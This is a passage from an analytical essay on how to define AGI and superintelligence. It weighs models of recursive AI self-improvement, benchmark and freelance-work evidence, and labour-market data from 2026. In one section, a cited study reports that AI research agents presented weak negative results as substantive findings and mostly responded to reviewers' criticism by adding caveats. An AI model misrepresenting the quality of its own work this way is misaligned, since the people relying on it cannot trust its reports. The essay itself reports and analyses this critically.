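Whether broad capabilities accelerate too depends on the pass-through, the percentage gain in broad capabilities from a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency. Broad capabilities grow at the growth rate of efficiency multiplied by the pass-through. If the pass-through is constant, they speed up whenever the algorithms do, but if it falls as the algorithms improve, the fall can cancel the speedup. Cunningham and colleagues therefore add a term called the superelasticity, the percentage change in the pass-through when efficiency rises by 1%. Broad capabilities accelerate if

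total elasticity + superelasticity > 1

or, in full,

ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C₁) × ε(C₁, A) + d log ε(C₂, A) / d log A > 1

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, Ȧ is the flow of new improvements, C₁ is narrow capabilities and C₂ is broad capabilities. ε(X, Y) is the percentage change in X caused by a 1% change in Y. The total elasticity consists of the direct effect of past discoveries, ε(Ȧ, A), and the indirect effect through narrow capabilities. The last term is the superelasticity.

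Suppose the total elasticity is 1.1 and each 1% gain in efficiency lowers the pass-through by 0.3%. Algorithmic progress accelerates, but the growth of broad capabilities slows because their sum is 0.8 (1.1 − 0.3), which is below 1. After efficiency has doubled ten times, the algorithms are improving twice as fast as at the start (2^(0.1 × 10)). The pass-through has fallen to an eighth of its original value (2^(−0.3 × 10)), so broad capabilities are growing at a quarter of their original rate. The table shows how the result changes with the superelasticity when the total elasticity stays at 1.1.

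| Superelasticity | Sum | Growth rate of broad capabilities after ten doublings of efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | 1.2 | 4 times the original rate |
| 0 | 1.1 | 2 times |
| −0.1 | 1.0 | Unchanged |
| −0.3 | 0.8 | A quarter |

Slower growth can still produce a large total gain. If the pass-through starts at 1 and keeps falling as in the last row, broad capabilities can eventually rise about 28-fold (e^(1/0.3)) but no further, however efficient the algorithms become. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that one could define broad capabilities by their economic value, and a 28-fold increase in that value would transform the world.

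The pass-through might fall because useful data are scarce outside the easily checked fields. Ordinary scaling could then produce AI that surpasses people at improving algorithms but not at other practical work. Cunningham and colleagues nevertheless guess that the superelasticity is close to zero, because capability has risen almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute. That trend comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmarks, and people mostly build benchmarks from tasks they can score. The trend is therefore weak evidence of how much improved algorithms help an AI with work that is harder to score, such as running a shop.

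The best evidence that progress is already accelerating has the same weakness, because it measures progress on the same index. It comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on unusual access to the company. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes the findings: capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own research probably caused most of the increase. Readers also can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

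Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. They imagine solutions to old mathematical puzzles and new materials from computational chemistry, but slow progress in messier fields. They also admit that this division is too simple, because a "narrow" acceleration would probably include most coding and much of mathematics, and would certainly have noticeable effects on the rest of the economy.

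### Learning from fewer examples

A narrow loop could still produce broad ability if it found a better way to learn. Current training methods need a great many attempts, which are easy to get in coding and mathematics because a computer can check each one. Suppose a model needs 10,000 attempts to master a task and its developer can run 1,000 at a time, so training takes ten rounds. That would take ten minutes if each attempt lasted a minute, but two and a half years if each were a three-month business negotiation. An algorithm that needed a tenth as many attempts would cut the two and a half years to three months.

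An AI designed to raise benchmark scores might discover such an algorithm along the way. Cunningham and colleagues mention a possible algorithm that would also let a model keep updating its weights while people use it. In their model, this discovery would raise the pass-through and so make the superelasticity positive. Broad progress could then accelerate for a time even if the total elasticity was slightly below one. For example, a total elasticity of 0.9 and a superelasticity of 0.2 add up to 1.1, which is above one.

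Todd (2026) argues in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress* that discovering more efficient learning algorithms is probably a verifiable task, so it could happen in as little as a year. This is plausible, because a researcher can limit the number of examples and measure how well each algorithm learns from them. Cunningham and colleagues are more doubtful. They think AI research agents might be good at making the concrete gains that benchmarks capture, but less good at major breakthroughs like this. In that case, the loop would mostly produce algorithms that help with narrow tasks.

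Even an AI that learns very fast needs data to learn from. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) cites Tom Reed's argument that, in most fields other than coding, the relevant data will become available only when AI is in use throughout the economy. An AI can't work out from first principles how a particular hospital handles its night shifts. If Reed is right, better algorithms would shorten the stage of learning from real-world use but not remove it, and broad ability would depend partly on how quickly organisations adopt AI.

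### A two-year lag or a growing chasm

Todd thinks people who expect AI to remain narrow mistake being worse at some tasks for improving slowly at them. He estimates that AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check. He argues that verifiability is a matter of degree, so the usual training techniques still work on these tasks but take longer, and some skill carries over from tasks that are easy to check.

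His most useful evidence is LMCA, a benchmark from the non-profit Redwood Research that contains more than a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. It compares the models' scores for each argument with experts' scores. The models have improved steadily for three years. If the trend since 2023 continues, they will match the experts in the first half of 2028. Todd also cites a benchmark of realistic legal tasks from the company Harvey. GPT-5.4 completed none of them in March 2026, but by November GPT-6.2 could complete about 16%.

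His other examples are less convincing. About 20% of books are now more than a quarter AI-generated, and these books earn about 10% of revenue, but the fact that people buy them doesn't show that AI can write a good novel. In a *New York Times* quiz, readers preferred AI text to passages by celebrated authors more than half the time. That is impressive, but the quiz didn't test whether AI can write a plot. Ken Griffin, who runs one of the world's largest hedge funds, said in January 2026 that AI's output was mostly "garbage". Four months later he said that AI agents were doing in hours or days work that had taken people with doctorates weeks or months. This is one executive's impression, although the change in his view is rather striking.

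Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI has made rapid progress on verifiable tasks, but see "a growing chasm" between its performance on those tasks and on open-ended ones. They rely on a study that all three co-wrote, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The study gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

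The agents did all the engineering without help, and the research directions they proposed closely resembled the authors' own. But they tested these ideas on small or synthetic datasets, got negative results that proved very little, and presented them as substantive findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. AI reviewers pointed out many of the problems that human reviewers later raised, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They left more than half of the $3,000 unspent. The authors gave the agents' papers overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

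Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on one of the papers with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in its maker's software. They saw nearly all the same failures, so the first agents' software probably didn't cause them. The authors knew they were grading AI and may have preferred their own approach. The scores were so low that any such bias probably didn't change the verdict, but two papers are a tiny sample.

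This experiment shows a large gap, but finding out whether the gap is growing would require repeating the experiment with successive models and comparing the change with progress on verifiable tasks. Kirgis and colleagues plan to run it again with newer models. The verdicts may also be too coarse to reveal a trend. The LessWrong post *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes a test of 12 models, released over three years, on reproducing the same piece of research. An ability that seemed to appear suddenly turned out to follow a predictable trend, which measuring partial progress would have revealed years earlier. But reproducing known research has a right answer to measure progress against, and an open research question may not.

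AI's ability on open-ended tasks can stay a fixed time behind its ability on verifiable tasks even as the gap in task length grows. Suppose AI can do verifiable tasks that take a person 64 hours and open-ended tasks that take one hour, and that both lengths double every four months. Open-ended ability then stays six doublings, or two years, behind, but the difference between the two lengths grows from 63 hours to 504 in the first year. Todd could point to the constant lag and Kapoor to the growing difference, and both would be right.

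The dispute becomes substantive if open-ended ability improves more slowly. If the length of open-ended tasks AI can complete doubles only every eight months, the lag will grow from two years to three over the next two years. Todd concedes that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average. If so, they may be "a couple of years behind" today and further behind later.

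METR's latest test results fit either account. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that Kinniment and colleagues added longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's measurements. They asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Todd expects models to match experts at this kind of task in 2028. The results don't contradict him, because METR measured how good the models are now and he is extrapolating how fast they improve.

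Benchmark selection makes this question even harder to settle. Researchers can plot progress on a task only if they can score it, which means the task is at least partly verifiable, so benchmarks will tend to leave out the tasks on which AI is furthest behind. LMCA also has a ceiling, because a model that judged arguments better than the experts would disagree with them and lose marks.

Slower progress in judgement might not delay broad ability for long. ronbodkin modified AI Futures Project's forecasting model by separating two kinds of research taste. One is skill at choosing small experiments whose gains hold at full scale, which developers can check fairly easily. The other is skill at choosing measurements that reflect what people want from the research, which is much harder to check. In the original model, taste improves by three standard deviations per year of progress at the 2025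 pace. ronbodkin assumed half a standard deviation for the kind that is hard to check, and the predicted date for an AI that outperforms top experts moved from June 2027 to February 2029.

So a sixfold slowdown in one skill caused a delay of only 20 months, because the other gains kept compounding. This supports Todd's conclusion even if he is wrong that hard-to-check skills improve about as fast as the rest. But the figure of half a standard deviation is assumed rather than measured, and the model also assumes that AI improves steadily at this kind of judgement. If that improvement stopped, the delay could be far longer.

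### Freelance work as a test of breadth

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, is one of the better measures of broad capabilities. AI agents attempt real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, and evaluators judge whether each result is at least as good as the freelancer's. The score is the percentage of projects that pass. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at a high effort setting.

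This is hard to reconcile with the view that AI improves only at coding and mathematics. An evaluator judges whether the finished work is good enough, which is much closer to how clients judge work than automatic tests are. The score also rose more than sixteenfold in about a year. But some of that jump may come from the pass mark. If a model's work had been just short of professional quality on many projects, a modest improvement could have let it pass a large number of them, and the original 2.5% would not have shown how close it was.

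Anthropic's table also gives GPT-6 Astra about 21%, meaning that about four out of five of its freelance projects fell short of a professional's. Yet the model scored nearly perfectly on FrontierMath and, with its reasoning preserved, on ARC-AGI-3. Superhuman mathematics and fast learning in puzzle environments evidently don't yet guarantee competence at ordinary paid work.

The index still leaves out a lot of work. A freelance project begins with a written brief and ends with something the client can inspect. Managing a team, teaching a child over a school year, keeping a difficult customer for a decade and doing physical work don't fit this form. Somebody has also worked out what the client needs and written it down before the project begins, which is the hard part of many jobs.

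Reliability matters too. An agent that passes 41.3% of projects fails almost three in five, and a client who can't tell in advance which ones will fail has to check them all. The score doesn't account for that work.

The index also can't show what caused the improvement. Fable 5.2 may do better freelance work because AI helped to design it, or because Anthropic had more chips, data or staff. Fast improvement in broad work shows that narrow and broad capabilities are rising together now, but not that they would keep doing so if the other inputs stopped growing and the loop alone drove progress.

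### Four routes to superintelligence

Superintelligence requires more than breadth. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, describes a superintelligence as a system "more intelligent and cognitively capable than large organizations of humans". This is a higher standard than the usual comparison with the best individuals. A system could be better than any one engineer at every part of designing an aircraft and still do worse than the thousands of people at an aircraft manufacturer.

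Genewein and colleagues discuss four ways to get from AGI to ASI, and recursive improvement is only one of them. The other three are scaling up an AGI, a shift to a new kind of AI, and large groups of AIs that together become superintelligent. More than one can happen at the same time.

Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. Chips deliver about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar each year, spending on them grows about 2.5-fold, and algorithms become about three times as efficient, which multiplies to about elevenfold before rounding down. If scaling continued at the tenfold rate for a decade, effective compute would grow ten-billion-fold. For every copy of an AI that can run today, ten billion could then run, which is more than the number of people on Earth.

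Growth of this kind doesn't need a loop that gets stronger over time, because each factor could keep growing at its historical rate even if AI contributed no more to research than it does now. But this growth may not produce superintelligence. If each step in ability takes ten times as much computing power as the last, a tenfold increase each year produces only steady progress.

Cheap copies also make it easier to reach superintelligence through large groups of AIs. Even if spending on chips stopped growing, Genewein and colleagues expect the computing cost of a fixed job to fall at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion now would cost about $15,000 in eight years, and companies could afford much larger groups of AIs. A group might outperform a human organisation even if no member outperformed the best people, much as a company can build an aircraft that none of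 its employees could build alone. But copies of one model may share the same blind spots, so a million of them might not be as useful as a million different people.

A self-improvement loop could make growth much faster than exponential. Exponential growth doubles at fixed intervals, while in hyperbolic growth each doubling takes less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 24 months. Genewein and colleagues note that in finite systems, other limits normally slow growth long before that point and produce an S-shaped curve, but they don't know where those limits lie for AI research.

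The four routes can also overlap. If an AI research agent discovered a way for AI to learn from far fewer examples, the loop would have produced a new kind of AI, which might then need scaling. This overlap makes the loop a more important cause, but not a necessary one. An AI that surpassed every large organisation would be superintelligent even if human researchers had designed it from start to finish.

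### Separating the thresholds from the loop

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models the thresholds and the loop separately. The model has a scale of AI capability, on which today's level is 0 and the limit of the current research approach is 1. It places AGI at 0.5 and ASI at 0.8, purely for illustration. Whether the loop amplifies itself depends on a reproduction number, which resembles the number of people each infected person goes on to infect in an epidemic:

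R = χa ÷ σ

Here a is how strongly improvements in AI could raise research productivity, χ is the share of that gain that survives testing and integration into the next system, and σ is how quickly research gets harder. If a is 3, half the gain survives and σ is 2, then R is 0.75, and each improvement leads to a smaller one. If R is above 1, improvements compound. Cunningham and colleagues derive a closely related condition, but Burtsev also examines how R changes as capability rises. More of the gain survives as AI gets better, but research gets harder near the limit, so R can rise and then fall.

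The years in the table below are results from Burtsev, and the reproduction numbers follow from the same formulas.

| Strength of feedback (a) | Years to AGI | Years to ASI | R today | R at AGI | R at ASI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 1.50 | 1.49 | 0.60 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 3.75 | 3.72 | 1.50 |

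These are not forecasts, because Burtsev set the first row so that AGI would arrive in 2050 without any feedback, roughly in line with expert surveys, and chose the other values to show different kinds of behaviour.

In the first two rows, ASI arrives even though the loop never amplifies itself. At a feedback strength of 3, R exceeds 1 only between about 0.11 and 0.30 on the capability scale, so the self-amplifying period ends well before AGI. It still brings ASI forward by about 70 years. With the strongest feedback, the loop already amplifies itself today, five years before ASI. In this last case, defining ASI as a self-amplifying loop would mean calling an AI with today's abilities superintelligent.

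A self-amplifying loop may also never reach ASI. In the model, capability can't pass the limit of the current research approach. If Burtsev had placed ASI above that limit, even the strongest feedback would not have reached ASI until researchers found a new approach.

The loop also need not belong to a single company. In another of Burtsev's scenarios, three organisations share their advances freely. None has a self-amplifying loop alone, but together they do, because each one's discoveries help the others. They get from AGI to ASI in 2.8 years, faster than in a scenario where closed laboratories keep most of their gains to themselves. If the loop defined ASI, the industry as a whole would count as the superintelligence in this scenario.

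Burtsev explicitly defines the model's capability scale as a measure of research ability, not general intelligence, yet places AGI and ASI on it. This assumes that AI systems become more general as their research ability improves, which Cunningham and colleagues leave open. If the model had separate scales for narrow and broad capabilities, the loop could reach the top of the narrow scale while broad capabilities were still below AGI.

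### The loop as a warning of superintelligence

A self-improvement loop is a possible cause of ASI, not a definition of it, because the loop can run without producing ASI and ASI could arrive without the loop. An ASI would have to excel at AI research, but it would also have to excel at law and chemistry, and nobody proposes to define superintelligence by those fields.

Even people who take rapid self-improvement seriously treat the claim that the loop leads to superintelligence as a separate one. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) distinguishes the prediction that AI will soon automate AI research from the prediction that progress will then accelerate until superintelligence. METR's findings at Anthropic made him much more confident of the first and only moderately more confident of the second. He argues that a twofold speedup without a shortage of computing power rules out the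 most pessimistic views about such shortages, but that computing power could still limit progress later.

There is still a good practical case for treating the loop as the marker of ASI, because superintelligence is hard to recognise directly. LMCA compares models with experts, and the Remote Labor Index measures only whether work is at least as good as a professional's. Neither can distinguish an AI that is slightly better than people from one that is far better. To test whether a system surpasses a large organisation, evaluators would need an organisation to compete against it, probably for months and in many fields.

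An AI company is one such organisation. If AI made better progress than the company's whole research staff with the same budget, it would pass the superintelligence test in one very difficult field. Nobody would have to set up a contest, because the company would already be comparing the two when deciding how to spend its money.

Time is the stronger consideration. In Burtsev's illustrative world, ASI arrives 72 years after AGI without feedback, but less than six months after it with the strongest feedback. A government that waited for proof of superintelligence in law, medicine and every other field might get that proof too late to act usefully. And if Todd is right that better learning algorithms are a verifiable discovery, the loop could produce the algorithms that today's AI needs to become broadly capable.

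As with AGI, this is a reason to act on the loop early, not to name superintelligence after it. The loop also has weaknesses as a warning. Burtsev finds that a loop that has just begun to amplify itself is hard to distinguish from ordinary fast progress, because extra chips and researchers also speed up progress. Companies hold the data that could distinguish the two, and Anthropic's redactions show how little of it outsiders may get to see. Officials who watched only for the loop would also get no warning if a company reached superintelligence by running millions of copies of an ordinary AGI together.

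## Defining AGI by its effects on society

Most people care about self-improving AI because of how it might affect their jobs, health and governments. Some definitions are therefore based directly on those effects rather than on how AI improves.

### Work, upheaval and growth

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI took AGI to mean "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". METR's *AGI*, a short guide to definitions, lists it alongside two broader ideas. Transformative AI is AI that changes society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Growth thresholds instead require the world economy to grow at some very high rate, usually 10% a year, a figure associated with Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive. (Microsoft and OpenAI's contract used a profit figure, $100 billion.)

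In the charter, "most" could refer to the number of jobs, the hours people work or the wages they earn. Fletcher and Khan (2026) point out in *Pathways to AGI* that "humans" could mean the best person at each task, a randomly chosen person or an average. Physical work is presumably included, since people pay for it, so an AI that could do every office job but couldn't lay bricks or change a dressing might not qualify.

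The definitions based on transformative AI and the growth threshold sound similar, but AI could meet one and not the other. *AGI is not a milestone* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) notes that annual growth during the Industrial Revolution averaged less than 3% and was remarkable because it lasted for decades. AI could therefore match the Industrial Revolution and still fall far short of 10% growth, which doubles an economy in about seven years, compared with about 23 years at 3%. But growth was much slower before the Industrial Revolution, so someone who wants a comparable acceleration would require growth well above 3%.

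Growth can also have other causes. China's economy grew by nearly 10% a year for about three decades without AGI. The world economy has never done that, so a global threshold is less likely to be met without AGI. But building AI counts towards growth, as well as using it. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that US investment in AI hardware is $697 billion above its 2022 level, a difference equal to 2.1% of GDP. Except for the part spent on imports, this investment adds to GDP even if the chips are never used.

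GDP also misses some of the benefits. Cunningham and colleagues cite experiments suggesting that chatbots are worth far more to their users than AI companies earn from them. A free chatbot that gives good medical advice could improve millions of lives and barely affect GDP.

### Whether AI has to be doing the work

Narayanan and Kapoor read OpenAI's definition as describing the state of the world, so AGI exists only once people have put AI to work. Other definitions require only that AI could do the work. METR uses "AGI" for AI that automates nearly all non-physical work to an expert standard, including complicated projects that take months. Since METR also thinks AGI may or may not cause mass unemployment, depending partly on adoption, it evidently means AI that can automate this work, whether or not people use it to do so.

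Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed an "Economic Turing Test", which Fletcher and Khan describe. An AI agent does a job without revealing that it is an AI, and passes if the employer hires it. Mann would consider AI transformative once it can pass this test for 50% of "money-weighted" jobs. The test requires some employers to try AI, but not the whole economy to adopt it.

Weighting jobs by money can make a narrow system look broad. In a town with 90 care workers earning $30,000 each and ten software engineers earning $300,000 each, the engineers would earn $3 million of the $5.7 million in total wages, or about 53%. An AI that could do only the engineers' job would reach Mann's threshold, even though it could do just one in ten of the town's jobs.

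| Definition | Threshold | Must AI already be in wide use? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Outperforms people at most economically valuable work | Yes, as Narayanan and Kapoor read it |
| Transformative AI | Change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution | Yes |
| Growth threshold | World economy grows 10% a year | Yes |
| Economic Turing Test | Employers would hire it for half of all jobs, weighted by pay | No, but some employers must try it |
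| METR's usage | Can do the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level | No |

### The case for judging AI by its effects

Governments, workers and investors pay attention to AGI because they expect it to have large effects. If AI beat people at every exam and nothing else changed, only specialists would be interested. Defining AGI by its effects ensures that the definition reflects the reason for having one.

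Effects are also hard to fake. A developer can raise a model's benchmark score by training it on thousands of similar problems, but can raise a country's productivity only by making the model useful to many people. Real work includes most of what benchmarks leave out, such as vague instructions, difficult customers and mistakes that nobody notices for months. Statistical agencies collect much of the evidence, so the public doesn't have to rely on the company that built the AI.

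This protection is weaker for some measures than others. Profits depend partly on accounting, and a company laying people off may prefer to blame AI rather than poor sales.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

Narayanan and Kapoor made the best-known case against all such thresholds in an essay they wrote when OpenAI's model o3 had revived the debate about whether AGI was already here. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which was a real milestone for the Manhattan Project because nobody could mistake the explosion and the bomb changed the world almost immediately. They argue that the arrival of AGI will not be obvious and will not change the world so quickly, and that a company's announcement that it has built AGI therefore shouldn't change anyone's plans.

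Narayanan and Kapoor sort definitions of AGI into three kinds and find a serious flaw in each:

- **Impact on the world.** These definitions describe more than the AI. Whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether people let it run large experiments on patients, which Narayanan and Kapoor think they shouldn't. No laboratory test of the AI alone can settle that, and the definition doesn't help anyone predict the outcome.
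- **Internal workings.** These definitions require a system to understand, reason and learn as people do. Researchers can't easily observe this, and developers keep building systems that pass substitutes such as the Turing test without it. AI may also transform society long before it resembles a person in every respect.
- **Behaviour in controlled settings.** In practice this usually means benchmark scores, which developers can raise without making AI more useful.

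Narayanan and Kapoor separate capability from power. Capability is how well a system solves the tasks people give it, and power is its ability to change its surroundings. Dario Amodei's description of "powerful AI" includes both. Such a system could prove unsolved theorems, which takes capability, and order materials and direct experiments, which also takes permission. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can withhold that permission, and so keep control, however capable AI becomes. They expect businesses to have strong reasons to supervise AI, and want regulators to add to those reasons where necessary.

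The economic part of the argument is about diffusion, the spread of a technology into actual use. Before AI can transform an industry, people have to develop good products, train staff and reorganise work, and governments may have to change the law. Electricity, computing and the internet each took decades to diffuse, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades too.

When AI makes a task cheap, the task loses much of its economic value and workers move to tasks that AI can't yet do, so what counts as "most economically valuable work" keeps changing. A system's effects also depend on what people do after its release, so Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people can meaningfully call it AGI only in retrospect.

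They aren't convinced that AGI would ever bring 10% growth, either, because the slowest sector may hold back the rest. They also don't think a shortage of new findings is what limits science, and they note that inventing steam power wasn't enough to cause an industrial revolution in the Roman Empire.

Narayanan and Kapoor also say that we might have AGI while still being far from recursive self-improvement, "or vice versa". They doubt that AI progress can speed up without limit, but admit they could be wrong. They want early warning systems for self-improvement whatever happens to the term "AGI".

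### How fast AI spreads

The prediction that change will take decades is the easiest part of this argument to challenge. Electricity needed power lines and new machines, but a company can start using a new AI model on the day it comes out. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of British firms using AI rose from 61% to 71% in less than a year. In the US Census Bureau's survey, which gives much lower figures, the share rose from 18% of businesses in December 2025 to 25% a year later. The latest figure is 2.3 percentage points higher than firms had predicted six months earlier.

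But a firm counts as a user even if one employee occasionally asks a chatbot to write an email. The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used AI themselves for only about 1.5 hours a week. During electrification, redesigning factories around electric motors took longer than wiring them, and the large gains came after the redesign. A hospital or a tax office may need a similar redesign to benefit fully from AI. AI can speed up some of that work, for instance by writing the software that connects it to old databases, but it can't do much about a staff dispute or a law that requires a doctor's signature.

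In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expected AI to transform the global economy within 12 to 24 months of February 2026. They too think that people will hold AI back, but they think the bottleneck is checking its work. Suppose AI can do an eight-hour task in minutes, but a person needs two hours to check the result. Each employee can then approve four such tasks in a day instead of doing one, and a faster AI won't raise that number. This may explain why AI caught on first in chat, images and short pieces of code, where people can judge the output in seconds. It also suggests that AI will spread at very different speeds, taking perhaps a year or two where checking is quick and far longer elsewhere.

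Catalini and colleagues are much less confident than Narayanan and Kapoor that businesses will keep AI under supervision. A firm that skips the checks keeps the savings while other people bear much of the risk, so competition may push firms to skip them. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that capability and power are different, but the difference is reassuring only if people restrict AI's power. That depends on incentives, which the two groups disagree about.

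### Whether the verdict has to wait

Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AGI is recognisable only in retrospect is convincing for definitions that require adoption, but too strong for those that depend on what AI could do. Evaluators could test a sample of jobs instead of automating every one, just as pollsters interview a sample of voters. They could pick several hundred jobs at random, give an AI the access and training that a new employee would get, and compare its work with that of human recruits after six months. The trial would be expensive and would have to exclude some jobs, such as running medical experiments, but it would take months rather than decades.

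The changing threshold is also easier to deal with than it looks. Suppose AI takes over half of all work by value, and competition then cuts the price of that half by 95%. If people buy the same amount as before, the automated half accounts for less than 5% of the total value (0.025 ÷ 0.525). AI would be doing as much work as before, but not most of the economically valuable work. Under a literal reading of the charter, AI could keep taking over jobs forever without becoming AGI.

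Statisticians face a similar problem when they measure inflation, and one solution is to track the price of a fixed basket of goods. A definition of AGI could likewise use the jobs people did in 2025, weighted by their pay that year. If AI could do 80% of that work in 2035, the new jobs people had found since wouldn't change the result.

### Employment in 2026

US unemployment fell to 4.0% in November 2026, which rules out mass unemployment. But Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that the rate fell because the labour force shrank by about 178,000 people. Employers cut a net 6,000 jobs, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. Governments made all of the net cuts, while private employment grew slightly. Hiring is weak, but these totals can't show whether AI is the reason, let alone what AI is capable of.

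Layoffs that companies attribute to AI seem more informative. Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 from May 2023 to October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. As Lichtenberg notes, the count includes only announced layoffs that the company attributed to AI. It leaves out jobs that disappear because companies don't replace people who leave. In June, Goldman used a model to estimate AI's net effect at about 11,000 lost jobs a month in the affected industries, more than twice the monthly average in the layoff count.

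Announcements of job cuts blamed on AI reveal little about its capability. According to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 planned job cuts in May 2026 but only 1,265 in October, a fall of 97%, even though AI became considerably more capable over those five months.

AI's most visible effect on jobs is in construction. Goldman estimates that construction employment tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above its normal trend. This figure reflects how much companies are investing in AI, and the jobs would exist even if the finished data centres turned out to be useless.

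The damage is easier to see in particular occupations. Goldman finds that AI is holding back employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of tech. In its August report, Goldman said the effects were "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers" (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*), but by late October it described them in a memo as spreading to finance, telecoms and administrative services. Industries that use more AI also tend to have weaker job growth. This would be expected if AI were replacing people, but it doesn't prove it, because struggling industries may be keener to adopt AI.

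Employment may also lag behind AI's abilities. Goldman's Joseph Briggs found that companies have historically delayed automation layoffs until downturns (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). If they do so again, jobs could survive for years after AI can do them, and many could then disappear at once. A definition based on employment would then date AGI's arrival to the next recession rather than to when AI became able to do the work.

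### Call centres

Call centres should be among the first workplaces to lose jobs to AI, since so much of the work is answering routine questions. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* puts employment 5.3% below its peak in December 2023. Only eight of the 70 quarterly readings since 2009 were lower than a year earlier, and those were the last eight, so the decline is unlikely to be noise.

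Yet in the Philippines, outsourcing companies are still expanding. The industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). AI may even be helping it grow. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune (2026) that countries can trade labour more easily when language is less of a barrier. If AI lets a worker in Manila serve customers whose language she doesn't speak, her employer may hire more people while a call centre in a richer country closes.

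So a 5.3% decline doesn't mean AI can do 5.3% of the work. It might be able to do half of it, while cheaper service brings in more calls and cautious managers keep their staff. Or companies might be using AI that does the work rather badly because they've decided their customers will put up with it.

### What executives report

The broadest evidence from inside firms comes from Yotzov and colleagues, who worked with central banks to survey nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. About 69% of the firms used AI. But more than 90% of executives said AI had not affected employment at their firm over the previous three years, and 89% said the same about productivity. On average, executives estimated that AI had raised productivity by 0.29% over the whole period.

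The executives expected AI to have larger effects over the next three years, raising productivity by 1.4% and reducing employment by 0.7%. Yotzov and colleagues calculate that this fall in employment would mean about 1.75 million fewer jobs across the four countries. In a smaller British sample, executives expected about two-thirds of the reduction to come from hiring fewer people, which would not appear in counts of layoffs. American employees, by contrast, expected AI to increase employment at their firms by 0.5%.

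A productivity gain of 1.4% over three years is less than half a percent a year, far below 10% growth, but the survey couldn't have measured an expectation that high. Executives chose from five answers, the highest of which was an increase of more than 5%, and Yotzov and colleagues counted that answer as 7.5%. Even if every executive had expected productivity to double, the reported average would have been 7.5%. About 12% chose the highest answer, and nobody knows how many of them expected a much larger increase.

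The survey also ended before most of 2026's models came out, and it covered only existing firms. If AI lets three people start a company that competes with a firm of 300, the effect will first appear outside the sample. The results are therefore good evidence that the AI of 2025, as firms were using it, had changed little, but weak evidence about what it could have done if firms had used it better, and weaker still about the AI of late 2026.

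Other evidence supports this. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, also surveyed executives and found little sign of a near-term decline in overall employment, but a shift from routine clerical jobs towards skilled technical ones. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) finds that, among America's largest companies, those using more AI don't consistently earn more revenue per employee. Its data end in 2025, and less productive companies may have been more eager to try AI, which would hide some of the benefit.

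AI may have affected young workers more than the workforce as a whole, and national averages can easily hide a large change in a small group. Yotzov and colleagues cite an analysis of American payroll data in which employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to other workers. They also cite a Danish study that found almost no effect on pay or employment by 2024.

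AGI had therefore not arrived by December 2026 under any definition that requires adoption. The same evidence can't rule out AGI under a definition based on what AI could do, because firms that barely use a capable system will report much the same results as firms that use a poor one.

### Research or broad automation

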